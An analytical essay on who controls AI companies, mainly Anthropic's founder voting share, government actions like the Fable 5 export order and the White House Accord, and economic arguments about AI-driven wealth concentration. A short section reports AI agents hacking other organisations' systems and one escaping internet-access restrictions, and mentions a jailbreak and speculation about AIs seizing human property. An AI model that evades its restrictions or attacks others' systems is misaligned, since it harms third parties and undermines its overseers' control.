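The founders' power comes from a single share held by a company they own together. According to Anthropic's draft prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), this share carries 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally, including the election of directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Each founder has one vote on how to use the share, so four people can direct a majority of those votes. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. The share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining.

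The founders also own about 240 million ordinary shares each, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. These shares were worth about $20 billion per founder at the offer price and together make up roughly a tenth of the company.

The founders also influence the choice of future directors. Nasdaq allows only independent directors on a company's nominating committee, but it exempts companies with a controlling holder. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the sister of chief executive Dario Amodei, on the committee.

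The trust may not have the final say even over its own directors. Before Anthropic went public, a supermajority of investors could end the arrangement, according to Fortune's account of academic criticism. Mowshowitz reads the new prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Employees have their own class of stock, which carries votes on a few special matters.

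If he is right, the outcome of a crisis at Anthropic like OpenAI's in November 2023 could also depend on the staff. The trust's four directors could outvote the other three and dismiss Dario Amodei. The founders could then try to override the trust, but they would need enough employees to support them.

### Who decided to pause in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had hacked into other organisations' systems. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. In September it paused more training after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, and the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Anthropic also suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

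The companies presented these as their own decisions. No American law required them to stop, or to get a regulator's permission before starting again. OpenAI's management answers to OpenAI Group's board, which the foundation can replace. At Anthropic, the board could have overruled management by majority vote, and the trust chooses most of the board's members. Microsoft, Amazon and Google could not have ordered either company to resume training, despite their large investments.

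The best argument for protecting AI companies from their shareholders is that it could make it easier to pause training in response to a danger. A pause can cost billions of dollars in sales, and a board that feared being voted out might refuse to accept the loss. But the same protection would help founders who wanted to ignore the danger and keep training. Even a well-meaning founder may decide that stopping alone is pointless because competitors would carry on.

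Anthropic has given mixed signals about whether it would slow down for safety. On the day it went public, Dario Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. He added that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure", as Hindustan Times reported. But Mowshowitz reads the company's prospectus to mean that it will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too. The prospectus is probably the better guide to Anthropic's plans, because investors can sue over misleading statements in it, while courts often dismiss broad promises as sales talk.

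### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

Early in 2026 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then sanctioned the company under two laws that let the government exclude suppliers it considers a security risk. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within days.

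Anthropic sued, and on August 27 a federal court in California ruled that the department's designation of the company as a supply-chain risk was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). Anthropic had to challenge the sanction imposed under the other law separately, in a federal appeals court in Washington. In April, that court declined to suspend the sanction while the case continued.

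The department had a serious argument that elected leaders should decide, because voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces but cannot remove Anthropic's founders. A company whose AI the military depends on could effectively veto an operation that elected leaders had lawfully ordered. But when a supplier declines to provide a service, the government can buy from someone else, as it did here. This counterargument would be weaker if only one company had a suitable model. If the government could punish every refusal, the companies' limits on military use would last only as long as officials agreed with them.

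### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The government had more direct power over the release of Anthropic's models. On June 12, a few days after Claude Fable 5 launched, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*.

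The government was worried about a possible jailbreak, a way around the safeguards meant to limit Fable 5's use for tasks such as finding weaknesses in software. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known American use of export controls of its kind.

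The order left Americans free to use the models, but Anthropic shut them down for everybody. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day as part of an agreement with the government.

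A cabinet secretary took Fable 5 off the market in an evening, without a vote in Congress or a prior court hearing, and the founders' votes made no difference. The episode shows that the American government can stop a release when it wants to, but officials can also use this discretion to punish a company they dislike. The government gave a security reason for the order, but outsiders could not easily judge how good that reason was.

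Only ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order creating a much gentler process. Developers could volunteer to let the government vet their most advanced models for up to a month before release (Fortune, 2026). The details were confidential, and in September Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish them.

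### The White House Accord and the duties that bind

On September 29, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord calls for each company to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor, and give oversight to an independent board committee. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

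Trump called the standards "morally binding", as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reported, but nobody can enforce them in court. The text leaves open whether they could later become law. On October 4 Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who said it would examine existing law and consider what Congress could do. But the announcement gave the group no role in enforcing the accord, and Trump had ruled out federal AI regulation, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*.

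Anthropic's October prospectus disclosed a board committee on safety and risk, similar to what the accord's fourth requirement calls for. Its members were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, who was an official in Trump's first White House.

Some other duties do have legal force.

| Duty | Who has to comply | Who can enforce it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Balance profit with a public benefit | OpenAI and Anthropic | Shareholders with large enough holdings |
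| Consider only the mission on safety and security | OpenAI | The attorneys general of California and Delaware |
| Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, under California's SB 53 | Large developers of advanced AI | California's attorney general |
| Obey export-control orders | Companies under American jurisdiction | The Commerce and Justice Departments |
| Submit models for federal vetting before release | Nobody; it is voluntary | Nobody |
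| Follow the White House Accord | The six signatories, voluntarily | Nobody |

The penalties vary widely. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. A company with Anthropic's revenue earns that much in minutes. Violating export controls can lead to prison. The European Union's AI Act also binds American companies that sell in the EU, and allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue for breaking its rules on general-purpose models.

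### Executives who object to their own power

In February 2026, Dario Amodei said on a podcast that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the concentration of power in AI, which had happened "almost overnight, almost by accident" (Angelo, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*). Angelo points out that Amodei's company benefits from the rapid progress he warns about. Amodei replies that warning about the dangers of one's own products is bad marketing.

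Some critics think the warnings are self-serving. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulations that would help it against smaller rivals. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of scaring people so that regulators would eliminate open-weight models. Expensive rules can favour rich companies, which can afford the lawyers and auditors. But Sacks was a technology investor and LeCun's employer published open-weight models, so both had interests of their own.

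Other critics think the companies have done too little about the dangers they describe. Moran reports that a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers for knowingly building models that could cause catastrophic harm. On that view, an executive's public warnings are evidence that he understood the risk and went ahead, rather than a defence.

Amodei and his co-founders have each promised to give away 80% of their wealth. This would spread much of the income from Anthropic but almost none of the control over it. Lichtenberg calculates that each founder could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say over the controlling vote. Power is less concentrated in seven founders with one vote each than in Zuckerberg or Musk. Ordinary voting shares would have spread it further, but mostly among investment funds and other wealthy shareholders, and people without shares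 would still have had no vote.

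## Dario Amodei's hopeful forecast and his warning about wealth

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay about the good AI could do, in October 2024. He followed it in January 2026 with *The Adolescence of Technology*, about the ways AI could go wrong, including by creating fortunes large enough to "break society".

Both essays are about what Amodei calls powerful AI. He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone on a task for weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. That puts it somewhere between AGI and superintelligence. In 2024 he thought it could arrive as early as 2026. His hopeful predictions, which he calls educated guesses, cover the five to ten years after it arrives and assume that everything goes right.

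### What patients and poor countries gain

Amodei is most confident about medicine, where he expects AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. He estimates that biologists make about one discovery a year as important as mRNA vaccines or the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and that these discoveries drive more than half of the field's progress. He thinks they depend mainly on talent, because the same few people keep making them and because they often come years later than they could have. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize it could be used to edit genes.

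Millions of AI researchers might therefore make such discoveries ten times as fast. Amodei doubts they could make them a hundred times as fast, because cells take time to grow and some experiments have to wait for the results of others. The tenfold figure is his guess, and the whole timetable depends on it. If he is right, cancer deaths could fall by 95% or more, most mental illness could be cured, and people could live to about 150.

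Existing institutions would deliver most of this. Regulators would approve drugs faster, because a drug that works very well is easier to test. In rich countries, competition would lower prices and voters would demand access. For poor countries, Amodei points to campaigns like the one that wiped out smallpox, which can succeed even where health services are weak. He guesses that perhaps half the health benefits could reach the poorest countries within five to ten years.

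Amodei is less confident about income. He puts output per person at about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. His "dream scenario" is growth of 20% a year in the developing world, twice the rate the fastest-growing East Asian economies sustained in the late twentieth century. Half of that growth would come from better economic policy, with AI advising finance ministers and central bankers, and half from the spread of new technology. He says this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current output per person in five to ten years.

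After five years: $2,000 × 1.2⁵ ≈ $5,000

After ten years: $2,000 × 1.2¹⁰ ≈ $12,400

China's output per person is about $13,000, so reaching it would take the full ten years even in the dream scenario, and population growth would make it take longer. If the population grows by 2.5% a year, 20% growth in total output is only about 17% per person, which would bring output per person to roughly $9,700 after a decade.

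Rich countries would grow too. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei says the economy in general could grow by 10–20% a year, although his 2024 figures were for developing countries. If American output per person grew by 10% a year for a decade, it would reach about $195,000. Africans would be up to six times richer than today, but the dollar gap between them and Americans would be two and a half times as wide.

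Amodei gives several reasons why the gains may not arrive. Corrupt officials may take them, governments may refuse advice from an AI, and people may distrust new treatments. Automation could also hurt countries that have not yet industrialised. East Asia grew rich partly by exporting goods made with cheap labour, and cheap labour would be worth much less if machines did the work. Amodei says leaving poor countries behind would be a "terrible moral failure". He calls on AI companies, rich governments and philanthropists to prevent it, but describes no way for poor countries to make them do so.

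### A coalition of democracies

Citizens of democracies stand to gain fairer courts, easier access to public services and better ways of reaching agreement. Amodei is much less sure of this than of the medical gains. He sees no strong reason to think AI naturally favours democracy, because it also makes propaganda and surveillance more effective.

He therefore wants democracies to get powerful AI first, through what he calls an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and offer the benefits of AI to a growing group of countries in exchange for supporting its strategy to promote democracy. Eventually its opponents would be better off accepting the same bargain than competing.

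In this scenario, the coalition sets the terms and everyone else chooses whether to accept them. A poor country could get medicines and growth by joining, but it would depend on the coalition, which could withdraw both if the country changed sides.

In May 2026 Anthropic turned the strategy into requests to American policymakers. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) illustrates what policy could bring about by describing two possible worlds. In the world Anthropic wants, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's and the lead is growing. Every leading developer is based in the United States, and most of the world runs on American AI. In the other world, Chinese models are only a few months behind. China adopts them faster, its hackers get into more critical infrastructure, and Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap AI to much of the world.

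The paper makes three requests:

- stop chip smuggling, restrict Chinese developers' use of American chips in foreign data centres, and tighten controls on chipmaking equipment;
- punish distillation attacks, in which Chinese developers secretly collect the answers of American models and train their own models on them;
- promote exports of American AI.

The main uncertainty is whether these measures would produce such a long lead. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, yet it puts the American lead in models at just "several months". It says Chinese developers keep up through smuggling, rented foreign data centres and distillation. If they are instead keeping up mainly through their own talent and more efficient methods, closing the loopholes will gain much less than a year or two.

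Anthropic has a large commercial interest in the outcome. Chip controls would hold back its Chinese competitors, action against distillation would make its models harder to copy cheaply, and export promotion would bring it customers. It needs those customers because it has $417 billion in future leases for compute and infrastructure, according to its October prospectus, as reported in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026). This interest is a good reason to check Anthropic's estimates against independent ones, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. Amodei was already making the core of the argument in 2024, when Anthropic was far smaller.

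### Whether a lead for democracies spreads power

The best argument for the strategy is that the alternative could be worse. Amodei thinks a country without powerful AI could not defend itself against one that had it. He also rejects a simple balance of power, because several AI powers could hold each other in check while each repressed its own people. If some government is going to lead, it should be one that voters can remove. He adds that a lead of a few years would give democracies time to build AI more carefully.

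But the coalition of 2024 has become largely American. In Anthropic's preferred scenario for 2028, allies help set the rules but have no leading developer of their own. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan could still bargain because American companies need their chips and chipmaking machines, but most other allies would have little to bargain with. When the American government restricted Claude Fable 5 a month after Anthropic published the paper, citizens of allied democracies lost access too.

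Such a lead might also be hard to undo. Amodei warns that a lead in AI can reinforce itself. He uses this to argue that no authoritarian country should gain the lead first, but the warning applies equally to the United States. American voters can remove a president, but foreigners cannot, and they cannot rely on a rival power to restrain one either.

Americans would not be safe from their own government either. *The Adolescence of Technology* ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the actor Amodei fears most, followed by democracies with advanced AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

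Amodei proposes limits on democratic governments for this reason. He would rule out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely, and he suggests that branches of government other than the executive may need to help oversee autonomous weapons. He also wants close scrutiny of AI companies, since ordinary corporate governance exists to protect shareholders and is probably inadequate. However, none of the three requests in the 2028 paper would limit what the American government or developers could do with their lead. Anthropic's attempt to set such limits by contract led to its fight with the Department of Defense.

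The strategy would therefore spread the benefits of AI to any country that accepted the terms, but concentrate control in the US government and a few American companies. It could still be better than a Chinese lead. It would spread power as well only if the United States accepted limits on itself when it had the least need to.

### Fortunes in the trillions

Amodei's warning about wealth starts with John D. Rockefeller, the richest American industrialist of the late nineteenth century, whose fortune was about 2% of American GDP at the time. In January 2026 Elon Musk had about $700 billion, which was about 2.3% of American GDP of about $30 trillion.

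Rockefeller's share today: 0.02 × $30 trillion = $600 billion

Musk's share: $700 billion ÷ $30 trillion ≈ 2.3%

The 2.3% figure is Musk's wealth divided by one year of the country's output, so it does not mean that he owns 2.3% of the country. Amodei acknowledges this and uses the ratio only as a rough benchmark.

He then imagines AI, chip and software companies with revenue of $3 trillion a year. He reaches this figure by valuing all human labour at $60 trillion a year and supposing that AI does a quarter of the work at a fifth of the price.

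$60 trillion × 0.25 × 0.20 = $3 trillion

At ten times their revenue, the companies would be worth $30 trillion, and Amodei expects some personal fortunes "well into the trillions". But he measures fortunes as a share of GDP, and a trillion dollars would be a smaller share of a faster-growing economy. A fortune of $1.5 trillion is 5% of today's American GDP. If GDP grew by 10% a year for a decade, it would reach about $78 trillion, and the same fortune would be about 1.9% of it, slightly less than Rockefeller's share.

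In this example, AI takes over work that used to pay $15 trillion a year in wages. AI companies receive only $3 trillion of that, and the other $12 trillion goes to the businesses that buy AI, or to their customers through lower prices. Workers who found new jobs would recover some of the loss, but Amodei doubts that most could find them, because AI would learn the new jobs too. He predicts AI could displace half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years.

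Amodei's deeper worry is that if the economy no longer needs most people's work, they will lose their leverage and a few very rich people could control policy. He thinks this may already be starting. Data centres now account for much of America's economic growth, which gives the government a reason to go easy on technology companies and the companies a reason not to criticise the government.

His main remedy is progressive taxation, either on high incomes generally or on AI companies in particular. He tells billionaires that if they do not support a good tax, they will get a bad one "designed by a mob". A tax on AI companies alone would miss most of the gains in his own example, since their revenue is only a fifth of the lost wages. Any such tax also has to pass through the political system he fears the rich will control, so it would probably have to be enacted before the fortunes are made.

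Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought the essay more valuable for its remedies than its warnings. Quartz was more sceptical, saying the warning came from "a podium built out of venture capital". Amodei had partly anticipated this criticism. He wrote in 2024 that he usually says little about AI's benefits because a company that praises its own technology can sound like a propagandist. In the 2026 essay, he admits it is awkward for the head of an AI company to list AI companies among the dangers.

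### The founders' 80% pledge

Amodei presents the Anthropic founders' pledge to give away 80% of their wealth as part of a duty of the rich to help with the disruption from AI. *Anthropic's billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth* (Fore, 2026) reported an estimate of $3.7 billion for each founder in January, which would make the pledge worth about $21 billion. By November, the pledge was worth $112 billion at Anthropic's offer price, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). At that price, the founders would keep about $4 billion each.

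The founders are not obliged to keep their pledges, which the prospectus calls "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and they have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients. Other rich people's promises are a discouraging precedent. Fore notes that critics say most signers of the Giving Pledge, launched by Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett, have not followed through. The historian Benjamin Soskis finds that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. It is too early to accuse Anthropic's founders of failing to follow through, since they may have to wait up to a year after the November offering to sell most of their shares.

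Even if they pay in full, the money would cover less than three days of the $15 trillion in annual wages lost in Amodei's example. It could do far more for global health, where he says philanthropy and public programmes have saved tens of millions of lives. He says a problem as large as the lost wages will need government intervention.

Philanthropy is an even weaker answer to the objection about power. Donors decide which problems matter and who gets the money, and the recipients cannot vote them out. Donations can also buy political influence. In 2026, Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. A rich company spending money to shape policy is close to what Amodei warns about, even if people who support the cause may welcome it.

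Giving away shares doesn't necessarily mean giving up the right to vote them. Financial Express reports that Amodei can vote 4.6 million Anthropic shares that belong to donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose donors recommend where the money goes. His right to vote those shares is irrevocable, unlike the pledge, but they carry a tiny fraction of the total vote.

*The Adolescence of Technology* says that those at the forefront of the AI boom should be willing to give away "both their wealth and their power". Ten months later, Anthropic went public with its founders holding a controlling share. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* reports that the company justified this by calling the seven founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". That may be true, but it is an argument for keeping power. To give power away, the founders would have to transfer votes as well as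 money to people they could not direct or replace.

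## Why full automation could send most income to owners of capital

Amodei's warning about wealth concerns the people who get rich while AI companies grow. Philip Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, and Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, look further ahead in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025). They argue that once machines can replace workers, nearly all income will eventually go to the people who were richest at that point, or to their heirs. They give no date, and their forecast depends on governments redistributing little and people still owning the machines.

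Trammell and Patel build on *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, a 2013 book by the French economist Thomas Piketty. Piketty claimed that wealth tends to become ever more unequal, because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns, until wars, spendthrift heirs or heavy taxes interrupt the process. Trammell and Patel think this claim explains history poorly but is a good guide to an automated economy.

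### Why more capital has raised wages so far

Capital is everything productive apart from labour, such as a barber's scissors or the machines in a factory. So far, production has needed both. A carpenter gets little use from a third hammer, so each extra hammer earns its owner less than the last. Extra hammers also make carpenters more valuable, because somebody has to swing them. So when the rich save more and build more machines, the return on capital falls and wages rise, which limits inequality.

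There is good evidence that firms cannot easily swap workers for machines. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found this for American firms. The capital share in rich countries has mostly stayed between 20% and 40%, although the amount of capital has grown enormously. Piketty's main counterexample is Britain and France in the middle of the twentieth century, when capital was scarce but its owners received a smaller share of income than usual. Trammell and Patel reply that both governments regulated capital unusually heavily at the time. They also cite research in which the pattern reverses after leaving out housing and accounting properly for depreciation.

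Trammell and Patel use "full automation" to mean a world in which capital is abundant and machines can make every good and service, or a close substitute for it. People might still work, perhaps even for high wages, but production would not depend on them. Owners could keep adding robots without running out of people to operate them, so the return on each new robot would fall much more slowly than it does for machines that need operators.

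### The capital share in numbers

Economists often describe how capital and labour combine with this production function:

Y = (aK^r + (1 − a)L^r)^(1/r)

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and a is the weight on capital. The number r sets how easily capital and labour can replace each other, as measured by the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r). For example, if wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machines and firms respond by using 20% more machines per worker, the elasticity is 2.

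In a competitive market, each unit of capital earns what one more unit would add to output, which is aK^(r−1) × Y^(1−r). Multiplying this by K gives the total income of capital owners, and dividing by Y gives their share:

capital share = aK^r ÷ (aK^r + (1 − a)L^r)

Suppose that a is 1/3, L is 1, and capital grows from 1 to 10.

| | Elasticity 0.5 (r = −1) | Elasticity 2 (r = 0.5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
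| Capital share | 33% → 5% | 33% → 61% |
| Output | 1.00 → 1.43 | 1.00 → 2.96 |
| Total wages | 0.67 → 1.36 | 0.67 → 1.15 |
| Owners' total income | 0.33 → 0.07 | 0.33 → 1.81 |

If capital grows tenfold at an elasticity of 0.5, there are soon too few workers to use the machines. Owners' total income from capital falls to a fifth of what it was, while wages double. At an elasticity of 2, the extra machines remain useful without extra workers, and the same tenfold increase raises owners' income more than fivefold. More capital lowers the capital share when the elasticity is below 1, raises it when the elasticity is above 1, and leaves it at 33% at exactly 1.

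Wages rise by 72% even at an elasticity of 2, so the labour share can fall without making workers poorer. But if machines could replace workers perfectly, the elasticity would be infinite (r = 1). Wages would then stay at 0.67 no matter how many machines people built, and the capital share would reach 83% at K = 10 and 98% at K = 100.

### How fortunes grow apart

Income inequality would then depend on who owns the capital. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel estimate it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and probably well over 0.9 for shares in listed companies. The richest 1% of households own 54% of the listed shares that Americans hold, and the poorest half own 1%.

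If all income went to owners of capital and everybody owned the same mix of assets, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75. The highest any country has recorded is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. But poorer Americans hold about half their wealth in housing, and ordinary houses would be of little use for running a robot factory. The land under them would be worth little for that purpose too, since the price of a median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Trammell and Patel therefore expect automation to raise the value of company shares far more than the value of homes.

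Inequality would still settle at some high level if all owners saved equally and earned the same return. In practice the rich tend to save more and earn more, and small differences compound. Suppose two people invest $1 million each and never spend any of it. One earns 10% a year and the other earns 5%. After 50 years they have:

$1 million × 1.10⁵⁰ ≈ $117 million

$1 million × 1.05⁵⁰ ≈ $11.5 million

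One fortune is now about ten times as large as the other, and after a century it would be over a hundred times as large. In today's economy, abundant savings would limit this gap by pushing returns down, and the poorer investor could add money from wages. Under full automation, returns would stay high and few people would have wages to invest.

The rich can earn higher returns partly because ordinary savers can't buy some of the best investments. Companies often grow fastest while still private, when only founders, early employees and large investors can own them. Trammell and Patel calculate that private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and 19% by 2025. They attribute the rise to the growing importance of assets such as secret technology, which small investors can't easily judge and companies don't want to reveal. If a few people owned almost everything, companies would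 have even less reason to raise money from the public.

SpaceX and Anthropic have both gone public since the essay appeared, so anyone can now buy their shares, but private investors collected the gains from Anthropic's earlier growth. In a joint interview with Patel in June 2026, Trammell was less worried. He pointed out that private companies still make up well under 20% of the total value of American firms, excluding the smallest, and guessed that ordinary people would eventually find it easier to invest in the whole economy.

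New fortunes also displace old ones today, because people with little money can found successful companies. Trammell and Patel expect this to end when AI systems found the companies, since somebody will already own those systems. A child's wealth would then depend on how much the parents had and passed on. A family that spent its fortune could never earn it back, so rich families would have more reason to use trusts that stop heirs from spending quickly. American foundations must spend at least 5% of their assets a year, but a foundation that earned 30% a year would still grow quickly.

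### Countries without much capital

Poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones for about 75 years. They have many workers with little equipment, so imported machines and methods can raise output quickly. Under full automation, machines would produce no more by being near those workers, and each country's income per person would stay roughly in proportion to the capital it started with. The 20% growth in the developing world in Amodei's dream scenario would have to come from some other source.

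Natural resources could help some countries, but their owners receive only about 5% of the world's income. The poorest countries would get only that share even if they owned every oilfield and mine. Foreigners own many of them, including about half of South Africa's resources.

In the June interview, Trammell advised poor countries to start buying shares in the companies that will gain from AI, either through a state fund or by subsidising citizens' purchases. If returns are very high, even small savings will grow quickly. Alex Imas, who leads work on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, said the result depends on whether most of the benefits go to users, as with electricity, or the platforms keep the profits, as with social media. If open-weight models stay within six to nine months of the best models, companies everywhere can use AI, and Nigeria could share in the gains by buying an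 ordinary index fund. If a few private companies keep the profits, it will be much harder for Nigeria to buy a share of them.

### A global tax on capital

Trammell and Patel's main remedy is a high, progressive tax on capital, one of several ways to share income from AI. The tax would have to be global because investors can send new investment to whichever country taxes it least. Suppose an investor has equal capital in two countries and, when one raises its tax, puts all new investment in the other. The low-tax country would have twice as much of the capital as the other after more than eight years at a 5% return, but after about seven months at a 100% return. Robot factories wouldn't need skilled workers nearby, so they could also go anywhere, perhaps even to international waters or outer space.

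A country that refused to join could attract so much capital that it outgrew the countries trying to punish it. Trammell and Patel have a "tenuous hope" that AI itself might help governments monitor each other and keep their promises. They also admit that the tax would slow growth, since growth in a fully automated economy depends on how much people save and invest, but they would accept slower growth to limit inequality.

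### Whether the capital share would reach 100%

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts that AI could raise the capital share but doubts that it would approach 100%. People keep adding machines only while the next one earns enough to cover its loss of value and reward savers for waiting. Albrecht guesses that savers need 3–5% a year. AI hardware might lose about 30% of its value a year, mostly because newer models make it obsolete. A new machine would then have to earn at least 33% of its value a year, however many machines there already were. If the return fell below that, people would stop adding machines, and the capital share might stop rising at 70% or 80%.

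In the production function above, capital's eventual share of income depends heavily on this hurdle, even when capital easily replaces labor. At an elasticity of 2, the yearly return on capital falls from 33% at K = 1 to 18% at K = 10, and approaches 11% as K grows further. If investors need 8%, capital grows forever and its share approaches 100%. If they need 15%, growth stops at about K = 33, with a capital share of 74%. If they need 33%, capital never starts growing. These figures are only illustrative.

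Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital* (2026), replies that it makes no sense to ask how easily capital can replace labour in a world where it already has. That is a fair point about a fully automated economy, but Albrecht is mainly asking whether and how the economy would become fully automated. The dispute matters less for inequality than it seems, because even if capital's share of income stopped at 75%, most people would still receive only a small part of total income if stock ownership among Americans didn't change.

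Albrecht also argues that workers would end up paying the capital tax. If savers insist on a certain return after tax, they invest less until the return before tax rises enough to make up for the tax. With fewer machines, each worker produces less, so wages fall. A global agreement would stop investors from moving their money abroad, but they could still spend it instead of saving it.

In the example where investors need a 15% return, a tax on a quarter of the return means machines must earn 20% before tax. Capital shrinks from about 33 to about 6, and total wages fall from 1.71 to 1.00. The tax raises 0.31, so workers would be worse off even if they received all of it. The easy substitution of machines for workers behind Trammell and Patel's forecast makes the loss larger, because firms cut back more sharply on machines when they become expensive.

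Albrecht's objection weakens as wages become less important, since people who live on public payments have no wages to lose. A heavy capital tax therefore makes more sense after full automation than in the decades before it. Mowshowitz adds that in such a rich economy, even a very small tax could keep everybody in comfort. But a small tax wouldn't stop the largest fortunes from growing further ahead of the rest.

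### Whether property rights would survive

Mowshowitz agrees that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their assumptions, but objects that they leave the most doubtful ones unstated. They assume that humans will survive, keep owning most capital and manage it sensibly, and that the law will respect property claims of any size. If AIs can own property, the best investors among them will end up with most of it, and if they can't, they will have trouble doing business. He notes that groups with great wealth but little power have often had their property taken, and thinks AIs might eventually do the same to humans.

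This objection makes Trammell and Patel's essay much weaker as a prediction, but doesn't refute it, because they presented it as an exploration of what follows from Piketty's model. Dividends, like a basic income under narrow control, would last only as long as the people or AIs enforcing the law allowed them. Trammell and Patel hope that ordinary people could keep some political power even after their work lost its value, but that is at least as uncertain as the economics.

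Mowshowitz also questions whether inequality would matter if everyone were rich. He would happily accept a thousand times his present wealth and a cure for ageing, even if other people owned galaxies. But he agrees that people often have good reason to fear large fortunes, because wealth brings power.

### Work that people want from people

Even when a machine could do a job, people might keep earning wages for it because customers prefer a human. Imas applies this idea to much more than ballet and live music. For example, machines could take over a doctor's paperwork while patients still paid extra for a person to explain a diagnosis and comfort them. If everything machines made became very cheap, people could spend most of their income on such services, and wages would remain a large part of the economy.

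Imas and his colleagues tested this preference by selling art prints for real money. When they told buyers that only one copy existed, buyers offered much more for a print by a human than for one by AI. When they said there were 500 copies, offers for the human print fell sharply, while offers for the AI print didn't change. Imas concludes that people were paying for a connection with the artist. The experiment is decent evidence about art, but weak evidence about how much extra people would pay for a human accountant.

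Trammell thinks machines will probably keep producing new things to buy. A Mongolian centuries ago might have predicted that his descendants would have all the horses, yurts and yogurt they wanted and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented thousands of other products, and spending on singers stayed negligible. But Patel noted that computing's share of the economy has shrunk even as the number of transistors has multiplied perhaps a trillion times. Trammell admits that either outcome is possible.

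Investors could direct most spending to machines, even if everyone else preferred human service. Patel pointed out that Mark Zuckerberg hires martial arts instructors but keeps most of his wealth in Meta, which spends it on data centres. If some rich people always want to build more machines, they will save the most and eventually own most of the capital, so most spending would go to machines.

### What happens to wages on the way

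Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model the years leading up to full automation. They divide work into tiny tasks and rank them by how much compute a machine needs to do them. As technology improves, machines can do harder tasks, and displaced workers move into the remaining ones, which pushes wages down. The same progress encourages investment in machines, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable and pushes wages up. If automation outpaces investment, wages can collapse before machines can do everything.

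| Scenario | What machines can do | Wages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Business as usual | A steady fraction of the remaining tasks each year, but never all | Rise indefinitely, at roughly the pace of the past century |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | Rise at first, then collapse |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | Collapse much sooner |
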